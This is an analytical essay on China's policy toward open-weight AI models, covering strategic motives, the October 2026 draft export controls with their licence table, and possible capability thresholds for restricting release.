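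The commercial case for open weights also doesn't explain why a company would skip safety tests. It could still get the publicity, foreign users and goodwill if it spent a few weeks testing its model for biological and cyber misuse before publishing the weights. Releasing a powerful model without such tests, or without showing anyone the results, is better evidence of carelessness than the decision to publish the weights.

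### What Beijing gains from openness

On 30 September 2026 Concordia AI published "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", Gabriel Wagner's analysis of how China weighs the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Concordia AI usually defends China's record on safety, so its decision to ask this question suggests that the answer isn't obvious in Beijing either.

The benefits of open release are large. Roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now come from Chinese base models, according to Trivium China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives examples from countries friendly to the United States. Japan's Rakuten based its flagship model on DeepSeek V3, with some government funding, and Singapore's national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Companies have also been able to export open models without a licence.

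Chinese official bodies describe the risks of open-weight models differently. In July Xi urged the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may settle on "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models.

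In a piece published with Graylin and colleagues, Kristy Loke sees openness as a long-term strategy of China's leadership that grew out of American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from 2018. Xi told scientists then that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. The leadership concluded that China needed its own technology as well as continued links with innovators abroad. DeepSeek's success in late 2024 showed that free models could bring China both influence and ideas. On her account, Xi's July speech completed a policy that had been developing for years.

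Loke also thinks that whether future Chinese AI has open weights is "almost beside the point", because openness includes sharing know-how and infrastructure. If so, Beijing could stop the release of its most dangerous models without abandoning its strategy. She expects it to ban clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities" while it experiments with risk tiers and pre-release testing. She cites the light approach to generative AI rules since 2023 as a precedent, but those rules dealt mostly with forbidden content, so they give little indication of how officials would handle a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses.

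Schaefer, of Trivium China, also stresses strategy, but sees open release as a geopolitical position that only a major security incident might reverse. In his CNAS paper, Remler objects to the spread of Chinese models regardless of what Beijing intends, so his objection is little evidence of how officials see the risk.

Officials had been considering limits for months before Schaefer made her claim, apparently without a major incident in China to prompt them. By 7 July 2026 they had discussed export restrictions with AI companies, possibly covering open models. RANE reported that they also considered making leaks of Chinese model technology a national security offence, which suggests they feared losing secrets. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes it as unclear whether the discussion came from concern about AI's behaviour or about leaking know-how.

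### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed banning or restricting the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A large model's weights and other core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

The first is training with at least 10^26 calculations, a threshold that President Biden used in a 2023 order. No Chinese model had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The second is having at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models exceeded, including Kimi K3. The third is a place in the world's top ten on a major ranking of anything from general performance to number of users.

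How the licence works depends on how the technology leaves China. The Commerce Ministry's published answers to questions about the draft set out the main routes:

| What a company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes a restricted model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
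| Offers a restricted model through an app or online interface | No licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No licence |
| Exports AI technology on the prohibited list | Ban |

The ministry said that companies with automatic licences could, in most cases, export as soon as they had reported. This supports the headline of Concordia AI's 29 October newsletter, which described the controls as "not the end of open weight". So does early practice. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the list is only a draft. etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing.

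The controls could still become stricter in practice. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology, and that such licences usually take ten working days for imported goods. He thinks the ministries want to monitor open releases more than to obstruct them, but they can now delay or block one. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned clients on 17 November that the exemptions were not yet in force. Three days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) found that the scope of both the list and the registration duty was still unsettled.

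The ministry gives safety as one reason for the rules. A spokesperson said that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control" and keep dangerous tools from non-state actors, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A commentary on the Hong Kong site HK01 instead presents the list as a way to protect strategic assets in fields where China leads. ChinaTalk similarly classes the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property.

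The routes in the table support that second reading for large models. The ministry justified easier treatment for a company's own cloud abroad by saying that the risk there is relatively controllable. Yet it proposed the same treatment for open release, over which the company has no control. If the ministry's main worry had been misuse, it would have treated the two differently. The thresholds are also based on how large or prominent a model is, and a smaller, obscure model might be more useful to a criminal.

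### When would open release show indifference?

Publishing a weak model is almost no evidence of how a government views AI risk, since a worried government and an indifferent one would both allow it. Open release becomes strong evidence of indifference only when the model is capable enough that a worried government would step in.

For biological weapons, a reasonable threshold would be tests showing that a model, with its safeguards removed, could guide people without expert training through steps that normally defeat them, and could help them more than models already in circulation. For cyberattacks, it would be tests showing that a model could break into well-defended networks with little human guidance. If regulators knew of such results and still let the developer publish the weights, commercial and diplomatic benefits would no longer convincingly explain the decision. If nobody had run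 the tests, the failure would be negligence, which is the more plausible charge against Chinese developers today.

Defensive uses make the cyber threshold harder to set. Lawfare recounts that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, it ran a Chinese open model on its own machines. It did in hours what would usually take days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. The ability to exploit software flaws from start to finish without help would therefore be a better test than the ability to find them, which is a poor test on its own.

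The closest thing China has to a threshold for release is the yellow line in the framework that Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia. The framework calls for restricting access to models above that line. Taken literally, this rules out publishing their weights, but no company is required to follow the framework.

Among bodies with legal power, the two ministries have come closest. According to Colville's summary, their draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and replicating itself. Akin's version adds that the technology must be capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The automatic licences cover only restricted technology, so openly releasing a model on the prohibited list would be illegal unless the technology was already public.

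If the ministries adopt and enforce this rule, it will be the best evidence so far that Beijing will limit openness because of danger. But it would leave gaps. The phrase "replicating itself" appears in a passage about malicious code, so it may refer to a computer worm rather than an AI model that copies itself to escape control. None of the AI entries Colville lists mentions help with biological weapons. AI that finds and exploits software flaws is only on the restricted list, so a company could apparently publish it with an automatic licence. And export rules don't address the danger of a criminal inside China using the same model.
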